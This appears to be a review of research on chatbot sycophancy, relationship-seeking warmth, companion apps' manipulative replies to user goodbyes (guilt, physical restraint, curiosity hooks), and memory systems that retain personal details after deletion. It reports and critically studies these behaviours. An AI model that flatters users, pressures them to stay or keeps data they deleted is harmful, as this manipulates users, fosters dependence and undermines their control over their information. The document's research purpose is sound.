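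By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral version (*d* = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic chatbot also reported being less satisfied with their social interactions away from it, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (*d* = 0.20).

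The researchers detected no difference in time spent with other people (*d* = −0.03), or in emotional wellbeing between the three versions of the chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt no less understood by other humans than those with the neutral one, and they were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. They also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found this effect after single conversations.

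This pattern makes the fall in satisfaction less certain. The trial was designed to test four primary outcomes, and only one, the inclination to seek advice from AI, showed an effect. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers had listed it in advance and corrected for multiple comparisons, which makes a fluke less likely, but the result still needs a second trial. Because the comparison is with the neutral chatbot, we also can't tell whether sycophancy lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral version raised it.

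The unchanged social time likewise shows only that sycophantic and neutral chatbots took up, or freed, about the same amount of time. Using any chatbot might still reduce contact with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely, spent more time socialising and met more people in person. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so if the effect is real, sycophantic advice is unlikely to be its main cause.

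### The narrowing gap

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that people judge their friends against the chatbot. Being understood by a friend takes time, explanation and some risk of embarrassment. A sycophantic chatbot provides much the same feeling immediately, so friends may start to seem like hard work even though they have not changed.

Their evidence is the difference between how understood people felt by other humans and by their chatbot. With the neutral version, humans led by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version, they led by only 0.13. The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect runs through a third variable, called the mediator. It multiplies two numbers:

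indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the sycophantic chatbot changed the gap, and *b* is how much satisfaction differs between people whose gaps differ by one point, after controlling for which chatbot they had. The gap shrank by 0.43 points. The reported indirect effect was −0.079 points of satisfaction, which implies a *b* of roughly 0.18. The total difference in satisfaction was 0.19 points, so the gap accounts for about 41% of it.

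Random assignment supports only the first of those two numbers. The researchers decided who got which chatbot, so they can say that sycophancy narrowed the gap, but they did not control how large each person's gap was. A person who had a bad week with friends might report feeling both misunderstood and dissatisfied, and this would count towards *b* even though the chatbot caused neither feeling.

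Using a difference as the mediator adds to the problem. Feeling understood by friends is close to being satisfied with them, so any measure that includes it will tend to track satisfaction. But the chatbot mainly changed the other part of the difference, how understood people felt by AI. Multiplying the chatbot's effect on the difference by the difference's association with satisfaction can therefore produce an indirect effect even if feeling understood by a chatbot does not affect satisfaction. When the researchers tested that feeling alone, it did not explain the fall in satisfaction. They take this as a sign that the comparison with humans is what matters, and they may be right, but the same result would appear if their explanation were wrong.

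Percentages from mediation analyses are also easy to misread. For the growing inclination to seek advice from AI, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect, the helpfulness of the conversations for 48% and good mood for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they cannot be separate shares of one effect. The mediators overlap, because someone who feels understood usually finds the conversation helpful too. A stronger test would change the comparison directly, for instance by having some participants talk to an attentive friend between sessions, and then measure whether satisfaction recovered.

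### When affirmation helps

Many users value affirmation and give good reasons for it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, all from the second half of 2025. Some people said the chatbot's validation had helped them recognise abuse, get through a mental health crisis or calm an autistic meltdown. A few credited it with saving their lives. One commenter, who said they worked in mental wellness, praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking help took courage.

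Other users of the same forum described harm. One user with health anxiety said that ChatGPT gave statistics about illnesses whenever asked and then offered more, which kept the worry going. Another had pursued a project because of the chatbot's praise and gave it up on learning how freely it praised everyone. Several worried that isolated people were being encouraged to drop friends who disagreed with them. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and 9% negative, but they counted emotional words, a method too crude to show that opinion was evenly split.

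Much of the help in these accounts did not require sycophancy. Asking for help may well take courage, and a person who describes being hit by a partner is right to call it abuse, so affirmation is warranted in such cases. One user defended ChatGPT by citing "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. A therapist can accept a client completely and still question what the client plans to do. The users who benefited may have needed warmth and acknowledgement more than agreement.

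A sycophantic chatbot supports users who have misread a situation as readily as those who have read it correctly. It could tell both a frightened partner and a controlling one that they are right to be angry. Some users in the forum noticed this and stopped trusting the chatbot's praise, including praise they may have deserved. Others wrote instructions asking it to challenge them, or learned to skip the compliments.

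Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt affirmation to the context instead of removing it, and suggest that it may serve a therapeutic purpose under professional supervision. Forum posts cannot show how often it does, because people who feel better usually credit whatever they were using at the time, and those misled by constant agreement may not know it. *Characterizing the spiral*, which examines AI-associated delusions, argues that feeling understood may itself make a false belief harder to question. The posts do show that a chatbot that withholds support would deprive some people of something they value. The neutral version in the three-week trial withheld support, and its users felt less understood.

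### Small effects and large numbers of users

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A fall of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale would be hard for any one person to notice, but a small shift in the average can increase the number of people at the bottom. If satisfaction follows a bell curve and everyone's score drops by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people below the line that used to mark the lowest 5% would rise to about 7.4%. Among 100 million users, that would be 2.4 million more people who are very dissatisfied with their social lives.

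The calculation holds only if everyone moves by the same amount. An average of 0.2 could also come from a large fall among a few people and none among the rest, which would call for a different response. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects on the trial's primary outcomes were concentrated among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, which gives some support to an even spread. But such tests need very large samples and can easily miss a small group who react badly.

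Making a commercial chatbot somewhat less sycophantic would probably change satisfaction by less than 0.19 points. The trial compared a deliberately sycophantic chatbot with one with affirmation removed, on topics where agreement was likely to be a mistake. Commercial chatbots may fall between the two, and users are also right about some of the matters they raise.

The figure could rise or fall with longer use. Someone who consults a chatbot daily for two years has far more exposure than participants had in the trial's 12 conversations, and may eventually call friends less often if they come to seem like hard work. But compliments that arrive with every message may also stop meaning much, and friends would then compare more favourably again.

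## Warmth, simulated emotion and appeals to stay

A chatbot can seem caring without agreeing with the user. It can offer sympathy, claim to have missed them or beg them not to leave. In their UK trial, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, and followed those users for four weeks.

### Design of the UK trial

Of the 2,028 adults who signed up in spring 2025, 1,996 talked to the chatbot at least once and 1,820 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five strengths of relationship-seeking (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and kept it fixed throughout. The chatbot's style ranged from formal and impersonal at the low end to expressing feelings and claiming experiences of its own at the high end.

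Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They were also randomly assigned either to discuss emotional topics, such as health, careers and relationships, or to debate UK policy. Half had a version with memory of earlier chats, but this made little difference to most results.

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. On Fridays they answered questions about attachment, including how much they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers call this separation distress. Participants filled in wellbeing questionnaires before the first week and at the end of the fourth.

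Another 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and answered a second survey about a month later, with no conversations in between. The researchers randomised the strength of relationship-seeking, the topic and memory within each study, but not who joined which study. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but a difference in results between a month of use and a single session could still reflect differences between the people in each group.

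Most of the results compare the two relationship-seeking versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the two cool ones (λ = −0.5 and −1), leaving out the unaltered model. So an effect of 6 points is the difference between a chatbot made warmer than usual and one made colder than usual. A company that made an ordinary chatbot warmer would probably see a smaller change. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the effect may come from the model agreeing with users more.

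### Moderate warmth had the most appeal

Over the month, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions an average of 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cool ones. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points, well within the range expected by chance.

More warmth was not always better. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings. Leaving aside topic, memory and time, it has this form:

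predicted rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁λ + *b*₂λ² + *b*₃λ³

The estimate of *b*₁ was positive, and those of *b*₂ and *b*₃ were negative. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 doubles the positive term but multiplies the two negative terms by four and eight, so the curve rises and then falls. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at about λ = 0.5. Because the trial tested only five strengths, the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

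The researchers compare the drop at λ = 1 to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. On this account, heavy displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off because they expect neither from a machine. People in the calibration study did not notice a clear loss of coherence, which makes it less likely that the drop occurred because strong steering made the chatbot's writing worse.

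Commercial chatbots seem to be approaching the peak at λ = 0.5. The median model from 2025 matched λ = 0.28, and relationship-seeking had been rising by almost a point a year. One unit of λ corresponded to about 2.4 points, so the median model was about half a point short of the peak, or roughly six months away at that rate. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different automated graders and the trend may not have continued.

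The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement also shrank, from 11 points to 4. About half of the drop came from people tiring of those versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation, and the other half from people warming to the cool versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19.

Emotional topics also made the chatbot more likeable at first, by 3.9 points compared with political topics, but this advantage shrank with each conversation. People who discussed emotional topics found the chatbot less helpful than the political group did, by 4.3 points over the month, yet they came to rely on it more. The gap in reliance between the emotional and political groups grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.2 to 9.3.

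### Liking and wanting

Liking an experience and wanting more of it usually rise and fall together, but not always. A gambler, for example, may keep playing long after the games have stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking through ratings of likeability and engagement, and wanting mainly through separation distress.

Relationship-seeking raised separation distress by 6.0 points, the sense of being understood by 10.3, reliance by 2.7 and comfort with self-disclosure by 2.5. Over the four weeks, separation distress grew by 1.9 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, while the sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Both changes were steeper with more relationship-seeking.

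Most of the growth in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot and to a paid task that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. These losses could explain why distress rose over time, which makes the rise weaker evidence. They don't explain the 6-point difference between versions, since everyone was paid and everyone's conversations ended.

Two other measures relate to wanting. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session study, the version people had used made no clear difference to this rating a month later. The researchers also told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or leave at once. 44% said goodbye, even though it took time and earned them nothing.

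The goodbyes are harder to interpret. They were also common with the coldest version, so the relationship-seeking and cool versions did not differ significantly overall. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but the researchers did not randomise that comparison.

To see whether liking and wanting changed in different directions within individuals, the researchers estimated two slopes for each person, one for the daily ratings and one for weekly separation distress. They then grouped people by whether each slope was positive or negative.

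| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Dependency | Falling | Rising | 23.0% |
| Aligned disengagement | Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Satiation | Rising | Falling | 13.8% |

They expressed the effect of each version on the dependency profile as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

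number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

About 4 more people in every 100 fit the profile with relationship-seeking versions than with cool ones, or one extra person for every 23. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that the share rose from about 21% to about 25%. The increase was the same for emotional topics compared with political ones. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, about 9 more in every 100 fit the profile than among people who had neither (one extra person for every 11), a rise from roughly 18% to 27%.

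Random assignment supports all three comparisons, but the evidence for the first is not strong. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase, and the *p*-value of 0.025 would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test. The evidence for both conditions together is stronger (*p* = 0.002).

The dependency profile is not a diagnosis, because nobody in the trial was assessed for whether they had lost control of their use and whether it was damaging their life, as a clinician would ask. The profile also records only the direction of change, so it would include someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 while their ratings fell slightly, but not someone whose sadness fell from 90 to 85. Each slope combines the average trend with a personal deviation from it, so people whose answers showed no clear trend of their own would tend to count as "rising" in separation distress.

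Liking fell in about 41% of participants and wanting rose in about 68%. If the two were unrelated, 28% of people would have had both by chance, which is more than the 23% the trial found. The 23% figure therefore doesn't by itself show that liking and wanting tend to diverge. They moved together in most people, and the evidence that warmth makes them diverge comes from the differences between versions.

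### Mood, wellbeing and beliefs about AI

On average, people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks ended up no better or worse off than people who used an emotionally cool one. Kirk and colleagues combined their questionnaires into one score for emotional health, covering mainly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and another for social health, covering loneliness and contact with friends and relatives. The difference between the groups was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

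These intervals rule out all but very small average effects of warmth over a month, though every group in the trial had a chatbot.

People's mood improved by 2.5 points more just after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than after talking to the cool ones. The researchers measured this only for emotional conversations, and the lift in mood shrank over the weeks.

The topic mattered slightly more than the warmth. People who spent the month discussing their feelings and personal problems ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, those on emotional topics had not changed, while those on political topics had improved. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. That interpretation relies on comparing two studies to which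 people were not randomly assigned. The numbers also look doubtful, since the reported improvement of 0.09 is near the bottom of its confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25.

Warmth had larger effects on what people believed about the chatbot. People who used the relationship-seeking versions rated it 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although the average participant still saw it as more of a tool. Users of these versions also rated AI assistants in general as seeming 11 points more conscious, and their belief that such systems really are conscious or have feelings was 4.9 points stronger. A single session did not strengthen that belief.

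### Appeals to stay

In the trial, conversations were short and scheduled. On a companion app, the user decides when to stop, and some apps respond to a goodbye with a show of emotion. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how often this happens and whether it gets users to stay.

The first step was to check whether users say goodbye at all. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. They were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest.

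The team then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish.

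The paper's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%. Neither figure is the share of users who receive such replies, because the apps differ in size and most conversations end without a goodbye.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Around a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and another fifth pressed the user with questions. The rest mostly hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding them back. In 3.2% of these replies (about a dozen), the chatbot carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

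De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of these replies by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. A pop-up then told them to choose a farewell, and Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave straight away or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

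| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity: has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
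| Guilt: "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. The largest reported effect was up to 14 times the engagement, mainly because almost nobody kept talking after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply added three or four messages and less than a minute and a half of conversation.

In much of this extra conversation, people were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the chats in which the user had written again, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they were going. About 43% answered politely, including one person who told a pleading Jessie, "You take care of yourself too."

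Curiosity explained the success of the "one more thing" reply, and everyone in that group who wrote back showed some interest in what Jessie had to say. For all five replies, anger partly explained the effect on how much people wrote, but not on how long they stayed. Enjoyment explained none of it. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the curiosity reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points within minutes, but people didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than they otherwise would have.

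Guilt did not explain any of the results, even those for the reply written to provoke it. People who had known Jessie for 15 minutes may not have cared enough to feel guilty. In his 2026 review, De Freitas argues that such appeals work by triggering the urge to look after someone in distress, and predicts that they will have a stronger effect once people are attached. Nobody has tested this on users with an established companion. The follow-up compared 5 minutes of earlier conversation with 15 and found no difference, but neither is long enough to form a relationship.

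The experiments did not test replies that ignore the user's goodbye, so the effect of these replies on continued use is unknown. They were rare in the audit, and users might find it easy to leave anyway because the replies give them no new reason to answer.

In the table, guilt and restraint made people want to abandon the app, but the curiosity reply kept them longest and did not raise their intention to quit. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would therefore have no reason to remove the curiosity reply. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reported that curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they perceived an intent to manipulate them.

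The audit does not show whether companies wrote these replies deliberately. A model could also have learned them from training for engagement, or from the fiction and role-play in its training data. On Character.AI, users also write many of the characters. The results for Flourish show that a companion can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

### Feeling heard and short-term relief

Warmth also does people some good, at least briefly. The clearest evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one of its experiments, 1,381 people rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes with one of three GPT-4 chatbots: a caring companion, a general assistant instructed to be formal and avoid emotional responses, or a chatbot that could only do simple tasks such as converting units.

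Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and by 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the third chatbot. The difference between the companion and the assistant (*d* = 0.38) is a fairly direct measure of the effect of an expressive manner, though the companion also had a human name and every message from the assistant was labelled as AI-generated.

The researchers attribute most of the difference to feeling heard, the sense that someone has listened with attention, empathy and respect. On a 100-point scale, people rated the companion 71 for this and the assistant 25. The researchers attribute a smaller part of the difference to how well people thought the chatbot performed, for example in keeping track of the conversation. This is another mediation analysis, and they did not randomise how heard people felt.

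Asking people about loneliness beforehand might have prompted them to report an improvement, so De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment in which they asked only afterwards. Loneliness was still lower with the companion than with the simple-task chatbot (*d* = 0.40).

In the team's week-long study, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each 15-minute session, but the relief did not build up from day to day. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, though at least as fast in a control group that only filled in the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that the daily check-in may itself have felt caring.

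The evidence is weaker for their claim that a chatbot relieves loneliness about as well as a person. In their experiment, 54 people talked to a chatbot and 46 to another online worker, after the researchers had excluded about half of their recruits because they failed checks. Loneliness fell by a similar amount in both groups (*d* = 0.25 and 0.24), but the groups were too small to rule out a considerable difference. The chatbot also ran on GPT-3, which is now very old.

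UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a later trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

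Both sets of results can be right because they cover different periods. De Freitas's team asked people how lonely they felt within minutes of a chat, while the students reported on their loneliness after two weeks, by which time a fellow student could have become a friend. The psychologist Nicholas Epley argues in Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot does not create the experience that matters, the sense of being known by another person, "because, in the end, there's nothing there". The high ratings for feeling heard are evidence against the strongest version of this view, but a person can feel heard in one conversation without feeling known.

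Longer studies have not found lasting benefits either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika users who saw it as more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more, but the measure did not distinguish harm from benefit.

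Over a year, heavier chatbot use is associated with slightly lower wellbeing. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two gives a tiny indirect effect of about −0.02 standard deviations. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the researchers measured all three in the same survey.

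### Closeness in therapeutic apps

Closeness may do more good in a mental health app, because the app can direct a trusting user towards exercises or professional help. *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot* (Welstead, 2025) summarises University of Sussex research on feedback from 4,000 users of Wysa, one such app. Many called it a friend, companion or therapist, and a few called it a partner.

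The researchers describe a loop in which users tell the app something personal and feel grateful, safe and free from judgement. Some then feel more confident or energetic, which encourages them to disclose more, and over time they come to feel close to the app. Runyu Shi, one of the researchers, says an emotional bond "sparks the healing process of self-disclosure", but warns that users could get stuck in a loop in which nobody challenges dangerous ideas.

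The feedback cannot show that closeness caused the improvement, since users who were getting better anyway may have grown fond of the app. To test this, a trial would need to compare warm and cool versions of the app that offer the same exercises.

Somewhat stronger evidence comes from a six-week study of college students that De Freitas summarises in his review. Students with a companion designed for wellbeing became less lonely, felt better and felt more connected to their university than students without it. The benefit lasted longer than any in the trials of general companions, but the comparison group had no app, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from warmth.

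## Memory: what is stored, when it is used and what users feel

A language model keeps no record of its conversations. It starts each one with the same weights, so a chatbot can follow up on what a user said last week only if that information is in the text the model receives. Developers therefore add a memory system, which saves notes about the user and puts some of them into the system prompt.

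### From a remark to a reminder

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot, "I had a bad week." A typical memory system extracts a note from the conversation, stores it, retrieves it when it seems relevant and inserts it into a later prompt, and each of these steps can go wrong.

To extract memories, a language model summarises the conversation. In the UK trial, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o record facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, advice the chatbot had given and anything the chatbot had claimed about itself. If the model writes "User is struggling" instead of the more accurate "User had a bad week, 6 March", the note has no date to suggest later that the trouble has passed. The model can also attribute a remark to the wrong person. If the user pastes in a message from her sister containing "I had a bad week" and asks for help replying, the model may record the bad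 week as the user's.

Chatbots usually store memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories and found no user request for 96% of them. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests worded differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 95% of 7,051 memory updates.

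The system then stores the note alongside what it already has. In *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the companion company ZifaCorp describes a system with four layers: recent messages, session summaries, memories of particular episodes and a general profile of the user. A session summary becomes a lasting memory if the system rates its importance at 0.5 or higher, or if the conversation included an emotional peak. A tearful account of a bad week would therefore be kept even if the cause was minor. ChatGPT has a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from past chats. By OpenAI's own measure, long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

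Notes go stale when the system fails to update them. If a user mentions a bad week at work and later says work is going well, the system should mark the bad week as over. Otherwise it keeps both notes and may retrieve either one. Summarising can also turn an event into a trait. After a few rounds of merging, the bad week can become "User often feels low".

When the user next writes, the system looks for notes related to the new message. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, give the full calculation for Kim, a talking robot head. Their system converts every note and every new message into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, then measures how similar the lists are on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranks the notes by this score:

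score = 50 × similarity + strength

strength = (3*T* + 2 ln(1 + *N*) + 1.5*R*) × *E*

*T* falls from 1 to 0 over the ten days after the system stores a note. *R* falls from 1 to 0 over the twenty days after the system last used the note, and *N* is the number of times the system has used it. *E* ranges from 1 to about 1.7, depending on how much emotion a language model detected in the original remark.

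If *E* is 1.35 for the bad week, the note's strength is at most 6.1 on the day the system stores it. If the system never retrieves the note, its strength drops to zero within three weeks. But *N* never falls, so after five retrievals the strength can't drop below 4.8. That is enough to rank the note above an old, unused one that is almost 0.1 closer in meaning to what the user has just written. So a worry that the companion keeps bringing up becomes more likely to come up again.

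Similarity is also a poor way to decide when to bring up a memory. If a user writes "What a week! I got the job", the system may retrieve their earlier remark "I had a bad week" because both sum up a week, even though the user now wants to celebrate.

Finally, the system inserts the selected notes into the prompt. Kim's prompt includes an instruction to use memories naturally and not to force them all in at once. Some systems skip the selection step, such as the one in the UK trial, which added its accumulated summaries to the prompt every time. Even if the chatbot never mentions the bad week, the note can affect the reply, for example by making it sound worried throughout a cheerful conversation.

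### Keeping, inspecting and deleting memories

Developers decide what information a chatbot stores and for how long, when the chatbot can mention it, and who can inspect or delete it. Their choices vary widely. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five products using two invented users with 83 personal details each, including their health, finances and family history. The researchers revealed these details in ordinary conversations, without asking the products to remember anything.

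| Product | Details kept | Details visible in the memory list | Direct questions answered correctly after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | none | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | none | 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

The first two columns give shares of the 83 details, measured after the researchers deleted the chats but not the memory. The Replika figure in the first column is calculated from the average for all five products. A user who checked the memory list would therefore see about half of what ChatGPT had kept, and nothing in Copilot or Gemini.

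For the last column, the researchers deleted both chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail. They had chosen unusual details that the chatbots were unlikely to guess. ChatGPT still mentioned one user's ulcerative colitis, and Replika still revealed details about mental health and self-harm. Gemini revealed nothing when asked directly, but it did reveal details in response to more devious prompts.

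However, two days may be too short a wait. OpenAI says that when a user stops ChatGPT from using chat history, it schedules what ChatGPT remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days. Some of the details that Jarin and colleagues recovered may likewise have been scheduled for deletion. The audit also covered only free accounts in June and July 2026, and companies change these systems often.

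How long a memory lasts can depend on where the product stores it. ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, but what it picks up from chat history changes over time. Deleting a chat about a bad week does not delete a saved memory of that week, so OpenAI tells users to delete both. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, describes an option called "Don't mention this again" and a temporary chat mode. Temporary chats create no new memories but can still use existing ones unless the user chooses otherwise at the start.

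An assistant told not to mention a fact can stop repeating it without removing it from memory, as Ramesh (2026) points out in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* Ramesh built a memory for Gemma 3, Google's openly released model, in which each exchange had its own entries. Removing those entries prevented more disclosures than telling the model to forget. But a purpose-built test could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced other entries. A companion chatbot's profile has the same weakness, since deleting the entries about a bad week would leave "User often feels low" in place.

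A memory list might not show this history. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of how AI companions describe themselves, notes that users see what a memory contains at one moment, but not what the system has discarded or reinforced. A user who found the bad week in the list would not know that the system had already used it five times.

### What happens when researchers switch memory on

Participants in the UK trial whose chatbot had memory noticed it. They gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember their previous conversations, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot had no memory. But memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the chatbot, or to their emotional and social health. Its effects on attachment were also mostly null.

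Memory did change how people thought about AI. Participants whose chatbot had memory rated it 3.0 points closer to "friend" on a tool-to-friend scale, and rated AI assistants in general as 4.5 points more conscious. Warmth had much larger effects on both ratings.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of being known. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with the relationship-seeking versions still found it 13.2 points more personalised. If a chatbot already sounds as though it knows the user, remembering them may add little. The trial may also have understated what memory does in companionship, because half the participants were debating UK policy, where remembering personal details is of little use. The main statistical models did not include an interaction between memory and topic, so they could not test whether memory mattered more in emotional conversations.

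A shorter trial at Google DeepMind, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people talk to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of all their earlier sessions, another group's used answers from a questionnaire, and a control group's started afresh each day. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but no more so with memory than without it.

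In the conversation logs, participants disclosed more about themselves as the week went on, and the number of disclosures rose faster in the memory group. Over the whole week, that group averaged 3.34 disclosures to the control group's 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). The memory group did not report having shared more. If the effect is real, it could grow over time, because each disclosure gives the memory system more to bring up in later conversations.

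The memory group also accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions for using a household object (*d* = 0.17), but no more of its impossible ones, so they may have been more open to good ideas rather than too reliant on the AI. They found it less acceptable than the control group did for people to seek advice or care from chatbots, which is the opposite of what one would expect if memory drew people to chatbots.

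These smaller differences are all tentative. The researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested only when comparing average disclosures. Something besides memory may also have affected the results. After the first session, when the chatbot had nothing to remember, the memory group was already less inclined to take its advice (*d* = −0.35). The researchers think the instructions on how to personalise replies may be responsible, and these could have affected later results too.

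Aschenbrenner and colleagues found much larger effects in their robot experiment. They asked 43 people, mostly students, for six facts such as their favourite comfort food and dream destination. A week later, each participant watched two videos of Kim answering the same prompts. In one, Kim suggested ordering pizza, while in the other, Kim suggested the participant's own favourite, such as ramen, and added that they had called it their go-to comfort meal.

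Average trust rose from 3.21 to 4.09 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.62) and warmth from 3.07 to 3.91 (*d* = 0.56). Participants rated the robot fairly disturbing in both videos, at about 4.2 out of 7, but no more so with memory than without. Twenty-seven preferred the version with memory and 16 the one without, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The results are compatible with the UK trial's because the two studies tested people under different conditions. The students saw both versions, which made any difference easy to notice, while each participant in the UK trial experienced only one. The students also watched a robot recall preferences they had given on a form. They did not talk with it, and it never brought up anything painful. The experiment shows that being remembered makes a good first impression, but it doesn't show whether that impression lasts.

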